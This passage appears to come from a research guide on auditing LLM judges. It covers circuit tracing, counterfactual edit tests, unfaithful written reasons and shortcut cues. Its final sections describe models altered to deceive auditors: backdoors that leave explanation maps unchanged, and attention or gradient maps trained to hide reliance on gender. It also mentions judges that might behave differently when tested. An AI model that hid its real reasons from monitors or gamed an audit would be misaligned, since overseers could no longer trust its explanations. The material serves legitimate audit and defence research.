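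The circuits for 1-to-5 ratings and for category labels shared a core in the middle and late layers, which Feldhus and colleagues call the Latent Evaluator. Separate paths near the output turned the core's result into a number or a word. Setting the core's outputs to zero destroyed the models' ability to judge. In four of the five models, doing so damaged performance on knowledge tests less than removing a random set of the same size did, with one exception among the tests. But the core isn't used only for judging, since removing it from Qwen2.5-7B lowered accuracy on clinical questions from 78% to 48%. Random removals lowered it to 20%.

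If the core carries the judgment, its values should have the same effect in either format. Feldhus and colleagues tested this by copying them from a prompt that led to a 5-star rating into a prompt that would otherwise lead to a negative label such as "No". The table shows how often the answer became positive. An asterisk marks results from 26 pairs or fewer.

| Model | Sentence similarity | Whether one sentence implies another | Answer quality |
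|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 99.1% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5.1% | 4.0% | 41.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | no result | 4.2% | 22.2%* |
| Gemma-3-12B | 50.0% | 3.7% | 7.7%* |
| Gemma-3-27B | 96.8% | 0.7% | 5.3%* |

Feldhus and colleagues conclude that the core's judgment is stable and that the output paths often fail to pass it on. The results for Qwen2.5-7B fit this conclusion well. For the other models, they acknowledge that a failed transfer could also mean that the core's values depend on the format, though their other experiments point to the output paths. Under either explanation, tracing a model as it gives 1-to-5 ratings provides an auditor with only weak evidence about the same model when it answers "supported" or "unsupported".

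### What the verdict leaves unreported

*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026), the largest study of this kind, intervened on 41 judges, most of which chose the better of two answers. The study copied the final position's values from a run with the two answers swapped and recorded whether the verdict changed. In the median judge, copying first changed the verdict for most items 58% of the way through the network, while the verdict became readable only at 91%. Copying took effect before the verdict became readable in 34 of the 39 judges with both measurements. These depths are approximate, because the study tested only ten depths, with 8 to 12 items per judge. When a judge scored a single answer against a rubric, as the shop's judge roughly does, the decision formed later, at 90 to 100% of the depth.

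An auditor who only reads the middle layers could therefore conclude that the verdict was not yet determined, even though those layers already held enough information to change it.

Attribution to internal components had a similar limitation. One common method credits each component with what it adds directly to the output score, but its ranking of components had a correlation of only 0.31 with the ranking from ablations. In a further analysis of the judges' biases, 82% of the effect passed through later components, which the method misses because it counts only direct contributions.

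A judge's internal values can also contain useful information when its verdict is wrong. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested 50 judges on a benchmark where the better-looking answer is worse. The verdicts agreed with human labels 45.6% of the time, but a probe trained on the same judges' internal values reached 84.6%. Much of that success may come from length, since always choosing the shorter answer would score 79.9%. After they removed the influence of nine surface features, including length, the probe still scored 68.6%, compared with 50.7% when trained on shuffled labels. The internal values therefore seem to contain information about quality that the verdicts don't reflect. On two benchmarks that scored one answer at a time, however, reading the internal values gave no advantage.

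Mukherjee and Sitaram acknowledge that their experiments don't show whether the judges used the decoded information to reach their verdicts, which is what an auditor usually wants to know.

#### A jury with the reference answer

Evidence from inside a monitored model should also not be taken as evidence about its monitor, as Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) show in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*. DeepSeek-14B analysed 200 pieces of code for security flaws. Probes on its internal values could detect whether its written analysis contained steps such as identifying a vulnerability, with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.98. A jury of three OpenAI models then graded 59 of the analyses as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury had the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer, but its grades matched the human labels only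 42% of the time, compared with the 53% it would have scored by grading everything "correct".

In one case, DeepSeek-14B claimed that null characters in a piece of text would make a program write past the end of its memory. The jury accepted the analysis, but two human reviewers rejected it because the functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the same null character.

The contrast between the probes and the jury is weaker than it looks. The probes read DeepSeek-14B's internal values, not the jury's, and they detected whether a step was present, not whether it was right. A classifier that used only the text did about as well. Li and colleagues also chose cases where jury errors were unusually common, so the jury's 42% accuracy isn't typical. Still, the jury had everything it needed in its input and often gave the wrong verdict. A human expert with the same material agreed with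 the original labels much better than the jury did (a kappa of 0.56 against about 0.15, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

### What patching adds to an audit

Patching is stronger evidence than an attention map because the auditor changes something inside the evaluator and measures the result. But to get a usable pair of inputs, the auditor must first edit the passage and see the verdict change. That edit already shows that the verdict depends on the passage, so patching adds only information about which parts of the evaluator carry the effect.

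Tracing a verdict can reveal a bad reason behind it. Mukherjee and Sitaram found small groups of attention heads that contribute to position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. Ablating these heads cut the bias by 33 to 54%, compared with about 3% for random heads. If ablating them flipped the verdict in an audit, the auditor would have a reason to distrust it even if the right passage had also affected it.

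This work takes a lot of computation. Vasava and Jiang's experiments used about 800 GPU-hours for two fairly small judges, half of it for ablating heads. Mukherjee and Sitaram could read the internal values of five judges with 70 billion parameters or more, but the models were too large for them to intervene on. An outside auditor can neither read the internal values of a judge that a company offers only over the internet nor intervene on them.

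The paired inputs must also align token by token. Misspelled words and changed numbers often split into more or fewer tokens than the originals, which left Vasava and Jiang with as few as 20 usable samples for some measurements. An edit that changes "14" to "30" is probably easier to align than one that rewrites a whole clause.

#### Backup components

Ablation can miss an important head, just as removing one copy of the 14-day rule can miss the rule's influence, because what remains can compensate for what was removed. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) calls this self-repair. After an ablation, later components adjust and partly preserve the behaviour, so the test underestimates what the missing component did.

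*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measured the problem in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 heads. Earlier research had identified eight of them as backups for three others. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone placed a backup above an ordinary head only 60% of the time. Ranking them by how much that effect grew once those three heads were removed did so 94% of the time. An auditor who ablates heads one at a time therefore can't treat a small effect as proof that a head is irrelevant.

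The influence may also be spread too thinly across heads for this kind of test to detect. *How role-play shapes relevance judgment in zero-shot LLM rankers* (2025) studied models that judge search results and found that patching scores for individual heads stayed low throughout.

#### More than one circuit for the same behaviour

Different methods can also find different circuits. *CircuitKIT* (2026) reports two equally faithful circuits for a standard task, one of which contained none of the heads that earlier researchers had identified. In twelve tests across several models, circuits scored at least 0.91 under patching but from 0.24 to 1.00 under ablation. An audit report that names heads should therefore identify the method that found them and state whether a second method found the same ones.

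A search can also fail to find where a cue has its effect. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told a model that a Stanford professor believed a wrong answer, which often made the model switch to that answer. They then ran seven patching tests to locate the cue's effect. One scan over layers and positions found promising sites, but these failed on held-out cases, so an auditor who stopped after the scan would have reported a location that didn't hold up. The cue plainly changed answers, so the failed search doesn't show that the cue had no influence.

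### Transfer between evaluators

Auditors would save a lot of work if they could trace one judge and apply the result to others. The broad stages may carry over. Themis and Prometheus come from different model families, yet both move information to the final position in the middle layers and determine the rating in late layers. Llama-3-8B, the general model from which Themis was trained, follows a similar route, though its rating is readable at layer 28 rather than Themis's 26. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) cites further evidence that similar algorithms recur in models of different sizes and at different stages of training, even when different components carry them out.

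The details transfer less well between models. In the last layer, the feed-forward block pushes the rating in opposite directions in Themis and Prometheus. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared models' internal representations and found a similarity of 0.875 before the models reached a decision and 0.274 after, where 1 means identical. Findings about how a model processes its input should therefore transfer to other models better than findings about how it produces its answer.

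Even within one model, a circuit found for one task may not explain the model's behaviour on a slightly different task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested 136 pairs of task variants in three models. Each variant's circuit also explained the model's behaviour on the other variant in only 43 pairs. Mukherjee and Sitaram had better results with position bias, where heads chosen on one benchmark reduced the bias on others by 51%. But their quality probes, trained on one benchmark, did not transfer when applied unchanged to another.

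An auditor can use a published trace to decide where to look first, such as the middle layers at the final position, but has to repeat the trace on the judge under audit, with that judge's own prompt, answer format and kind of file. The auditor could guard against the kind of false lead that Li and colleagues found by holding back half of the pairs for a final test, as with attribution methods, and including random heads for comparison.

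## Changing the evidence and watching the verdict

An auditor can test any evaluator, even one available only over the internet, by changing the evidence and running the evaluator again. For the shop's judge, the auditor makes two altered copies of the file. In the first, the terms allow 30 days instead of 14, so the correct verdict on the draft reply changes from "unsupported" to "supported". Researchers call this a counterfactual edit. The second replaces "14 days" with "two weeks", which should not change the verdict. If the verdict changes correctly after the counterfactual edit on most files and rarely changes after the harmless one, the verdict depends on what the passage says.

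### Why the test needs a harmless edit

Suppose the counterfactual edit changes 60% of a judge's verdicts. If the harmless edit changes only 3%, the judge appears to be responding to the edited evidence. If the harmless edit changes 55%, the judge is mostly reacting to any difference in the text, or its verdicts vary from run to run.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, measure invariance, the share of verdicts that stay the same after harmless edits, and sensitivity, the share that change after edits that change the correct verdict. A judge that always answers "supported" has an invariance of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, while a judge that changes its verdict after every edit has the reverse. Averaging the two rates gives 0.5 for both judges, so an auditor should report the rates separately.

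Chen and colleagues asked seven judges whether scientific claims went further than their evidence. Human annotators decided which edits changed the correct verdict. At comparable settings, the judges usually kept their verdict when an edit didn't matter (invariance of 0.945), but they missed about two-thirds of the edits that did (sensitivity of 0.319). All seven were better at noticing edits that made a claim broader than edits that made it sound more certain, with an average difference of 0.121. Good results with one kind of edit therefore don't carry over to another, even on the same task.

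The direction of the change matters too. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a model wrote one response to satisfy each grading rule and another to violate it. In 493 such pairs, the verdict changed in the right direction 37.7% of the time and in the wrong direction 17.8% of the time. Counting every change as a success would have raised the result to 55.5%. (The responses in a pair probably differed in other ways as well, so this was a less precise test than changing one number.)

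Judges do follow some edits closely. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) tested four judges that check the values an AI agent passes to its software tools. On two benchmarks, replacing the correct value in the reference text with a wrong one made the judges accept the correct value 15 to 57 percentage points less often and the wrong one 20 to 58 points more often. The judges that Lee and colleagues tested often resisted swapped references, but those references contradicted general knowledge, whereas a judge can't have learned the values in one agent's log during training.

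The harmless edit can also make a suspicious-looking answer correct. Shah and colleagues kept an answer that cited an old internet standard and changed the date in the question to one before its replacement existed. In their pilot, one model flagged almost every old citation regardless of the date, so it would have looked excellent if tested only on faulty answers. They also counted a fault as caught only if the judge gave the right reason, so a judge got no credit for an unrelated complaint.

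### A grounding score for judges of images

The most detailed study of this kind of test used pictures. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, asked judges to grade written reasoning about an image. They put one false claim into the reasoning, for example that the tallest bar in a chart is blue. Then they edited the image to make the claim true, left the text alone, and checked whether the verdict changed. Their harmless edit was a re-encoded copy of the original image with the same content. The Verdict Grounding Score (VGS) is the difference between the two rates of change:

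$$\text{VGS} = \Delta_{\text{flip}} - \Delta_{\text{null}}$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{flip}}$ is the share of verdicts that change after the counterfactual edit, and $\Delta_{\text{null}}$ is the share that change after the harmless one. A judge that ignores the image scores 0 and a perfect judge scores 1. The score measures the judge's use of the image rather than its accuracy. A judge that is wrong every time therefore also scores 1, because its verdict changes with every counterfactual edit.

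Khanbayov and Kurban also ran a detection test on the unedited image. The judge scores the correct reasoning and the version with the false claim, and the detection rate is the share of cases in which the correct version scores higher. If both versions sound equally plausible without the image, a judge that ignores the image can't achieve a detection rate above 0.5 on average.

The study tested nine judges on four datasets: ChartQA (100 items), HallusionBench (104), MathVista (16) and ScienceQA (22). The table gives the ChartQA results. The formula for its last column is explained below.

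| Judge | Grounding score | Detection rate | Changes after harmless edit | Missed edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| VisualPRM-8B | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.12 | -0.02 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.29 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.21 | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
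| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | -0.05 | 0.51 | 0.08 | 0.48 |

The detection rate is higher than the grounding score in every row, as it was for all nine judges on HallusionBench. Of the 36 combinations of judge and dataset, only four were exceptions, all on the two small datasets. The two numbers were equal in three of them, and the detection rate was lower in the other. Khanbayov and Kurban noticed this pattern before they developed a theory to explain it. They then predicted in writing that a tenth judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, would show the same pattern, and it did on all four datasets.

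#### The formula for missed edits

Let $\pi_1$ be the share of original images in which the judge correctly reads the detail that matters, and $\pi_2$ the share of edited images. A judge that reads the original correctly will prefer the correct reasoning, so the detection rate equals $\pi_1$. Its verdict on the false claim changes only if it reads the edited image correctly, so $\Delta_{\text{flip}}$ equals $\pi_2$. Substituting these into the definition of VGS gives

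$$\pi_1 - \pi_2 = (\text{detection rate} - \text{VGS}) - \Delta_{\text{null}}$$

For LLaVA-OneVision on ChartQA, this is 0.65 - 0.21 - 0.03 = 0.41. The judge read 65% of the original images correctly but only 24% of the edited ones, so its low grounding score mainly reflects edits it missed.

The formula relies on three assumptions:

- The verdict depends on the image only through whether one detail matches the claim.
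- The judge scores both versions of the reasoning on the same scale, and can't tell them apart without the image.
- A judge that misreads the original image never happens to see the false value.

The last assumption fails when a detail has only two possible values, because every misreading then gives the false one. HallusionBench and MathVista both have this problem. Khanbayov and Kurban report a median missed-edit rate of 0.31 on their two larger datasets, but 0.15 on ChartQA alone. The smaller number is probably the better estimate, though it comes from a single dataset.

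#### Why an edit may not register

Some edits are hard to see. Khanbayov and Kurban dropped a fifth dataset, GQA, because human reviewers accepted only 70% of its edited images even after seven rounds of fixes. In 16 of 30 rejected images, the new colour wasn't noticeable. For ChartQA and HallusionBench, reviewers checked 50 edits from each dataset and accepted them all, so people could see changes that the judges missed.

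A judge may also perceive the change but let its expectations outweigh it, and the formula can't separate this from a failure to see the edit. When Khanbayov and Kurban varied how much a chart's bar changed, three of four judges did no better with larger changes, which should have helped if visibility were the main problem. The safest conclusion from a low score is that the verdict didn't follow these edits, for reasons the score can't be used to identify.

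### Full marks for detection and zero for grounding

The clearest false alarm came from Llama-3.2-Vision on ScienceQA. Each item showed a map of the United States with one state highlighted, and the reasoning named that state's capital. On the unedited maps, the judge scored the correct capital above the false one in all 22 cases, for a detection rate of 1.00. Moving the highlight to the false capital's state never changed the verdict, and neither did the harmless edit, so the grounding score was 0.00.

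An auditor with only the grounding score would have concluded that this judge ignored the map. The sample has only 22 items, but chance is a poor explanation for a perfect detection rate. The best of five judges detected 64% of the errors without the image, and a judge with that success rate would get all 22 right less than once in 10,000 attempts.

The judge did respond to the edits in this case. Its average score fell from 8.2 to 6.5, but its scores rarely crossed the threshold between a pass and a fail. Khanbayov and Kurban also asked the judge directly what the image showed, and its accuracy differed from the detection rate by 0.86, although the two are equal in the formula. The case is good evidence that a grounding score can raise a false alarm, but the formula's explanation of that alarm is wrong. An auditor who records the judge's numerical scores as well as its verdicts would find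 such changes.

Khanbayov and Kurban count six false alarms among the 36 combinations, each with a grounding score below 0.20 and a detection rate above 0.5. Four of those detection rates were between 0.51 and 0.58, which could easily happen by chance with about 100 items or fewer. The two convincing cases are this one and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on HallusionBench, which had a detection rate of 0.71.

A detection test can also confirm that something is wrong. On MathVista, Llama-3.2-Vision scored 0.00 on both tests because it gave each of the 16 items the same score in every condition.

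### From images to text

The main warning also applies to text. A verdict may stay the same after an edit because the edit affected the judge too little to change its answer, or because the judge could get the rule from prior knowledge or elsewhere in the file.

A model probably fails to perceive an edit less often in text than in charts or maps, since changing "14" to "30" changes the tokens it receives. A long file can still make the relevant text harder to use. Kumar and colleagues found that the share of errors a judge caught fell by 2 to 5 percentage points when the source was hidden among ten irrelevant documents. The missed-edit rates for charts and maps therefore shouldn't be used as estimates for contracts.

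The shop's auditor can easily adapt the detection test by leaving the terms alone and having the judge score two replies, one promising 14 days and one promising 30. If the judge scores the 14-day reply higher, it can tell the right period from the wrong one, but it may be relying on what it learned about other shops instead of on the terms. The auditor should repeat the test without the terms, or use periods that are equally plausible, such as 14 and 17 days.

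Such a test can easily leak the answer, as Khanbayov and Kurban's own work shows. In an early version of their ScienceQA test, judges without the map detected nearly every error because the reasoning named the highlighted state. After they fixed this, the question still named the state. Even with both problems fixed, a judge could usually rule out the false capital without the map because it was missing from the answer choices. Fixing this last problem cut the dataset from 48 items to 22.

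Replacing evidence is also more informative than deleting it. The four proprietary judges changed 77% of their verdicts when given a blank image, but only 57% when given an unrelated one. Some of the changes with the blank image were apparently caused by having no image content at all.

### Irrelevant labels and unmentioned causes

An auditor can also change something that should never affect the verdict, such as who wrote an answer. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six judges choose the better text in each of 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of stories, and briefly give a reason. They told the judge, for example, that one text dated from 2025 and the other from 1950, then swapped the labels and asked again.

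The table shows how much the swap changed the rate at which a judge chose the first text. It also shows how often the judge's reasons mentioned the label. Positive numbers mean the judge favoured the newer text, the educated author or the Black author.

| Label | Judge | Texts | Shift (percentage points) | Reasons that mention it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | GPT-4o | Explanations | 30 | 0% |
| Date | Claude 3 Haiku | Stories | 71 | 0% |
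| Date | Qwen3-235B | Explanations | 32 | 57% |
| Education | Qwen3-235B | Stories | 74 | 13% |
| Ethnicity | Qwen3-235B | Explanations | -3 | 46% |

Claude 3 Haiku's choices depended heavily on the date, but its written reasons never mentioned it. Qwen3-235B's reasons often mentioned ethnicity, even though the ethnicity label barely affected its choices overall. An auditor who searched the written reasons for bias would have missed the date's effect on Haiku and probably overstated ethnicity's effect on Qwen.

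These shifts are net figures. If 40 choices move toward the newer date and 10 move away from it, the shift is 30 although 50 choices changed, so a shift near zero can hide changes in both directions. Judges were also asked to give their choice first and then a short reason, which left little room to mention every influence. Even so, the experiment gives good reason not to treat a judge's failure to mention a label as evidence that the label had no effect.

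#### Explanations that change while the verdict stays the same

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, studied how labels affect the judges' reasons. Five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters acted as judges and compared pairs of summaries. In most experiments, both summaries were paraphrases with the same content, written by the same language model. The labels attributed each summary to either a language model or an older summarising program. The judges saw no labels, correct labels, swapped labels, or an official-looking badge that carried no information. In a further condition, they judged with swapped labels and then learned the correct ones.

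After the correction, judges with an ordinary prompt changed 76 to 85% of their verdicts, although the summaries were the same. Explanations also changed when the verdict did not. For Mistral-7B, about 43% of the explanations in these cases used language that matched the label, compared with 10% or less for three of the other judges.

Tapwal and colleagues also report that the explanations changed by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. By their formula, explanations with unrelated meanings would score 0.5, so these values are hard to believe for two explanations of the same verdict. The numbers may instead be the share of explanations that changed noticeably. The study reports no confidence intervals, so it is better evidence that labels can change explanations than of the size of the change.

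The proposed remedy makes the judge write notes on each criterion, with quotations from the texts, before it scores the summaries. It must base the scores only on those notes, and the scores determine the ranking. Under this procedure, learning the correct labels changed only 5 to 22% of verdicts. However, the procedure also made judges declare a tie in 82 to 94% of comparisons without labels. A tie is correct when the summaries are equivalent, but an auditor would still need to check that the procedure detects real differences.

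#### Testing a written reason

An auditor can test a written reason by changing the facts it cites. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) did this with models that decide whether patients qualify for clinical trials, editing rejected patients' medical records so that the models' stated reasons no longer applied. The decision changed in only 59.5% of cases for GPT-5 and 65.0% for GPT-4.1.

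In the remaining cases, the model may have relied on something it hadn't mentioned, or the edited record may have contained a mistake, since another model checked the edits and could have missed some errors. Still, a stated reason that fails this test is poor evidence of what produced the verdict. But written reasons do help an auditor decide what to edit. If the shop's judge writes that the terms allow only 14 days, the auditor knows to change that number.

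### Opposing evidence that the judge had written down

Some judges register the relevant evidence, but it doesn't affect their verdict. *Cherry-pick Override* studied this with fact-checking claims that a dataset labels "conflicting" because some evidence supports them and some refutes them. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia (a lack of oxygen). The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about long use of N-95 masks by patients with lung disease. A panel of three judges answered "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96, although "conflicting" was an option and the instructions favoured it.

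In one experiment, four judges had to list the evidence on each side before giving a verdict. The table covers the cases where they then chose "supported" or "refuted" for a claim labelled "conflicting".

| Judge | One-sided verdicts | Judge's own list had opposing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 27 | 18 (67%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 33 | 23 (70%) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 58 | 27 (47%) |
| Mistral Small 4 | 37 | 13 (35%) |

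In a separate test, the judges saw the same claims and evidence in a new conversation and had to say whether the evidence conflicted, quoting each side. GPT-5.6 Terra recognised the conflict in 29 of the 44 cases where it had earlier given a one-sided verdict, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45. Where a one-sided verdict was correct, they reported a conflict in only 8% and 12% of cases, respectively. The other two judges failed a validity check set in advance, so their results are inconclusive.

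The question in the new conversation may have alerted the judge to a conflict it hadn't considered while forming its verdict. The lists are stronger evidence because the judge had the opposing material in front of it when it answered. But listing evidence and then ruling against it can be reasonable if that evidence is weak. Calling such a verdict an error relies on the dataset's labels, which nobody has independently confirmed for these claims.

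These cases also produce low scores in edit tests. If a judge lists the lung-disease qualification and answers "refuted" anyway, removing the qualification probably won't change the verdict, even though the judge considered it.

The probability of the verdict word gives little help, because a judge that had to write its reasoning first had already settled the answer there. The word it chose had a probability of almost exactly 1, and in all 57 one-sided verdicts on conflicting claims, "conflicting" wasn't among the 20 most likely words.

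### When part of the input gives the answer away

An edit test is needed even when a judge is highly accurate on ordinary files, because the judge may get the right answer without making the comparison that the task requires. Xu and Gao (2026) show this in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, where judges read the log of an AI agent's run and name the step that caused the run to fail. In one log, the agent says a book is ready to be placed, although an earlier step shows that it hasn't found the book. A judge should have to compare the two steps to recognise the error.

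Xu and Gao checked whether that comparison was necessary by withholding most of the log, a method they call input restriction. They trained a simple word-based classifier that scored each step separately. It found the faulty step in all 311 runs of one agent and in 95.2% of 3,276 runs of another. GPT-4.1, which saw the whole log, found it in 58.8% of the 311 runs. A near-perfect score on this benchmark therefore can't show that a judge compared any steps.

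The benchmark's construction explains part of this. Its developers created each failure by inserting an instruction at one step and then letting the agent continue. In the 311 runs, the steps after the insertion contained no written reasoning, so choosing the last step with reasoning was right 99.7% of the time.

A judge may not use a clue even if it predicts the answer. To test whether judges used this one, Xu and Gao added reasoning to the steps after the error, which moved the clue but not the error. Judges without special training lost at most 9 percentage points of accuracy, while judges trained on the benchmark's labels lost 31 to 99 points from original scores of 99.7 to 100%. The trained judges had learned to rely on the clue, which their accuracy on the original logs did not reveal.

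Cases where the clue fails are also informative. On a second benchmark, GPT-4.1 and a classifier that saw one turn at a time each found 82 of 163 failures. But GPT-4.1 found 46 of the 81 failures that the classifier missed, so it matched the classifier's score partly by doing something the classifier couldn't.

The same problem affects other tests of judges. Chen and colleagues found that predictors using only surface features such as length reproduced 55 to 67% of the labels in five public datasets. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) gave two judges 300 claims with only irrelevant evidence. The smaller judge still gave 43 verdicts, 27 of which matched the reference labels, and the larger gave 21, of which 17 matched. Both judges rightly declined to decide on most claims, but most of the verdicts they gave would have counted as correct.

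The shop's auditor can prevent this by combining two versions of the terms with two versions of the reply:

| | Reply promises 14 days | Reply promises 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Terms allow 14 days | Supported | Unsupported |
| Terms allow 30 days | Unsupported | Supported |

A judge that uses only the reply or only the terms gets exactly half of these right. The judge described earlier, which rejects every reply when the terms allow less than three weeks, would also score 50%, although it would pass a test that only changed 14 to 30 in the original file.

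### Reading a successful result

Suppose the auditor runs the test on 200 files. The verdict follows the counterfactual edit in 190 of them and changes after the harmless edit in 4. On files like these, the judge's verdict usually depends on the return period in the terms. If the 200 files were sampled randomly, the verdict probably follows the counterfactual edit in 91% to 97% of similar files.

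This doesn't establish that the judge uses the period correctly. A judge that only checked whether the reply's number appeared somewhere in the terms would get all four combinations right if the terms mentioned a single period. But it would approve the shop's faulty reply if another sentence in the terms allowed 30 days for unopened goods. The auditor can add files with such exceptions, but each new edit rules out only the shortcuts it was designed to expose.

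The rate also doesn't show whether the judge used the passage in a particular verdict that the auditor didn't test. That verdict could be among the roughly 5% that don't follow the edit. If the shop kept the file, the auditor can edit a copy and run the judge again, which gives much better evidence about that case than an average over other files. But the new run may differ from the original if the judge's answers vary or the supplier has updated the model. Neither the rate nor the new run can be trusted if the judge behaves differently when it detects a test.

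## Attention and attribution maps altered to mislead an auditor

Researchers have repeatedly made large changes to models' attention or attribution maps while hardly changing the models' outputs. A supplier that expects an audit could do the same, so an auditor who would accept a map as evidence has to ask who could have tampered with it.

### Who could cheat

*Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) surveys more than 50 papers on such tampering and sorts the attacks by whether they change the data, the model or both. For an audit, sorting them by who could carry them out is more useful.

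| Who | What they can change | In the shop's case |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator's owner | The model, or the software that produces the map | The judge's supplier trains it to produce maps that look good |
| Someone who supplies the input | The text or image that the evaluator receives | The assistant's vendor slips text into the draft reply |
| Someone who chooses what to disclose | Which models, maps or verdicts the auditor sees | The supplier sends only the maps that highlight the right passage |

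The first two can also work together. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone builds into a model to be triggered by a particular pattern in the input. Baniecki and Biecek list one kind in which the pattern changes the prediction but leaves the map mostly unchanged. In the shop, the judge would approve a faulty reply while its map still highlighted the 14-day rule.

A dishonest owner has to fake reliance that doesn't exist to support the claim "the judge used the 14-day passage", but hide reliance that does exist to support "the judge ignored the applicant's name". The two are related because attention weights add up to 1, so lowering the weight on one word raises the weight on others. But keeping attention off a known list of words is easier than placing it on the right passage in every new file, so evidence that owners can hide reliance is only partial evidence that they can fake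 it.

### Hiding a model's use of gender

The best-known demonstration is *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019), in which Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues trained models to give almost no attention to certain "forbidden" words while still relying on them. In one task, a model classified short biographies as describing a physician or a surgeon. Most of the surgeons were men, and the researchers strengthened this link by removing most of the female surgeons and male physicians, so words such as "she" and "Mr." helped the model predict the profession.

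The table shows the results with the strongest pressure on attention. For BERT, the attention value comes from the head that gave the forbidden words the most attention. Each film review had an unrelated Wikipedia sentence attached, and every word of the review itself was forbidden.

| Task and model | Accuracy without the forbidden words | Ordinary model: accuracy, attention to them | Altered model: accuracy, attention to them |
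|---|---|---|---|
| Physician or surgeon, BERT | 95.0% | 97.2%, 99.7% | 97.4%, under 0.001% |
| Gender of the person, BERT | 72.8% | 100%, 99.7% | 99.8%, under 0.0001% |
| Film reviews, BERT | 50.4% | 90.8%, 96.2% | 90.2%, under 0.001% |
| Film reviews, LSTM | 49.1% | 76.9%, 77.7% | 61.0%, 0.07% |
| Film reviews, word vectors only | 48.9% | 70.7%, 48.4% | 48.4%, 8.7% |
| Recommendation letters, LSTM | 74.7% | 77.5%, 4.9% | 74.2%, under 0.01% |

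On the biographies, attention to gender words fell almost to zero, but accuracy stayed near 97%. The gap between 97.4% and 95.0% is fairly weak evidence that the altered model still used those words. The second row provides much stronger evidence, because pronouns alone determined the labels and no model exceeded 72.8% accuracy without them.

Hiding reliance reduced performance only slightly in most of these experiments, but accuracy did fall in the last three rows. Pruthi and colleagues suspect that the two simpler film-review models were too small to learn both things at once. The model for recommendation letters was no more accurate than one that never had the forbidden words, so it may really have stopped using them. Accuracy also dropped from 99.9% to 92.9% when a model had to copy a sequence, and a standard score for English-to-German translation fell from 24.4 to 20.6. Milder pressure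 on the translation model cut attention to the matching source words from 20.6% to 7.0% and lowered the score by only 0.7 points.

The altered models kept their accuracy through mechanisms that also occur in unaltered models. In the LSTM, information from the pronouns had already spread to neighbouring positions, so the model still identified gender correctly for over 99% of people when Pruthi and colleagues set its attention to the pronouns to exactly zero. The simplest model can't move information between words, so it represented the pronouns with larger numbers, which let a tiny attention weight make a large contribution. Setting those weights to zero reduced its accuracy to about 50%. Multiplying each weight by the size of the value it applies to would probably have exposed the simplest model's use of the pronouns, but not the LSTM's.

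#### What three readers concluded

Pruthi and colleagues also showed three graduate students maps from the ordinary and altered LSTM versions of the physician-or-surgeon model. For 50 biographies per model, the students judged whether gender had influenced the prediction. They said it had for 66% of the ordinary model's predictions and none of the altered model's, although both models used gender and were about 96% accurate.

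The students also rated how well the highlighted words explained the predictions, from 1 to 4. The ordinary maps got 3.00 and the altered maps 2.67. Maps from a third model, which Pruthi and colleagues built with Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial method, got 1.00 because they usually put all the attention on one uninformative word. The maps that deceived the students still highlighted sensible words such as "medicine" and left out only the incriminating ones. Three participants are too few to estimate how often auditors would be deceived, but the students agreed with each other almost perfectly.

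### Gradient maps that highlight the wrong word

Gradient maps can be falsified. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) altered BERT classifiers so that their gradient maps highlighted the first word of the text, whatever it was. On film reviews, the first word ranked highest in 8.3% of the ordinary model's maps and 99.5% of the altered model's. Alteration also raised the rate to 98.3% on a task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, and to 97.4% on biographies. Accuracy changed by no more than about 0.3 percentage points, and on the two tasks where they compared individual predictions, the ordinary and altered models agreed on at least 98%.

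So an owner can make a map show reliance that the model doesn't have. But the first word is always in the same place, while the 14-day passage could be anywhere in the terms. To produce convincing false maps, a judge would have to find the relevant passage in each file and then leave it out of the verdict. The effect was also weaker (49.0%) for questions about a supplied passage, the closest of the four tasks to a judge's work. Neither limit should reassure an auditor much, since language models are now far better at finding relevant text than they were in 2020.

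Another altered model hid its use of gender by shifting the highlighting to common words such as "the". The average gradient score of gender pronouns fell from 15% above that of other words to 56% below.

Both alterations had little effect on Integrated Gradients. The first word ranked highest in 2.8% of its maps for the altered film-review model, compared with 2.2% for the ordinary one, and gender pronouns still scored well above average. This fits the method's implementation invariance (models that compute the same function get the same maps), because the altered model computed nearly the same function as the original. But after Wang and colleagues also retrained the original classifier to make the deception easier, the first word ranked highest in 47.8% of the film-review maps.

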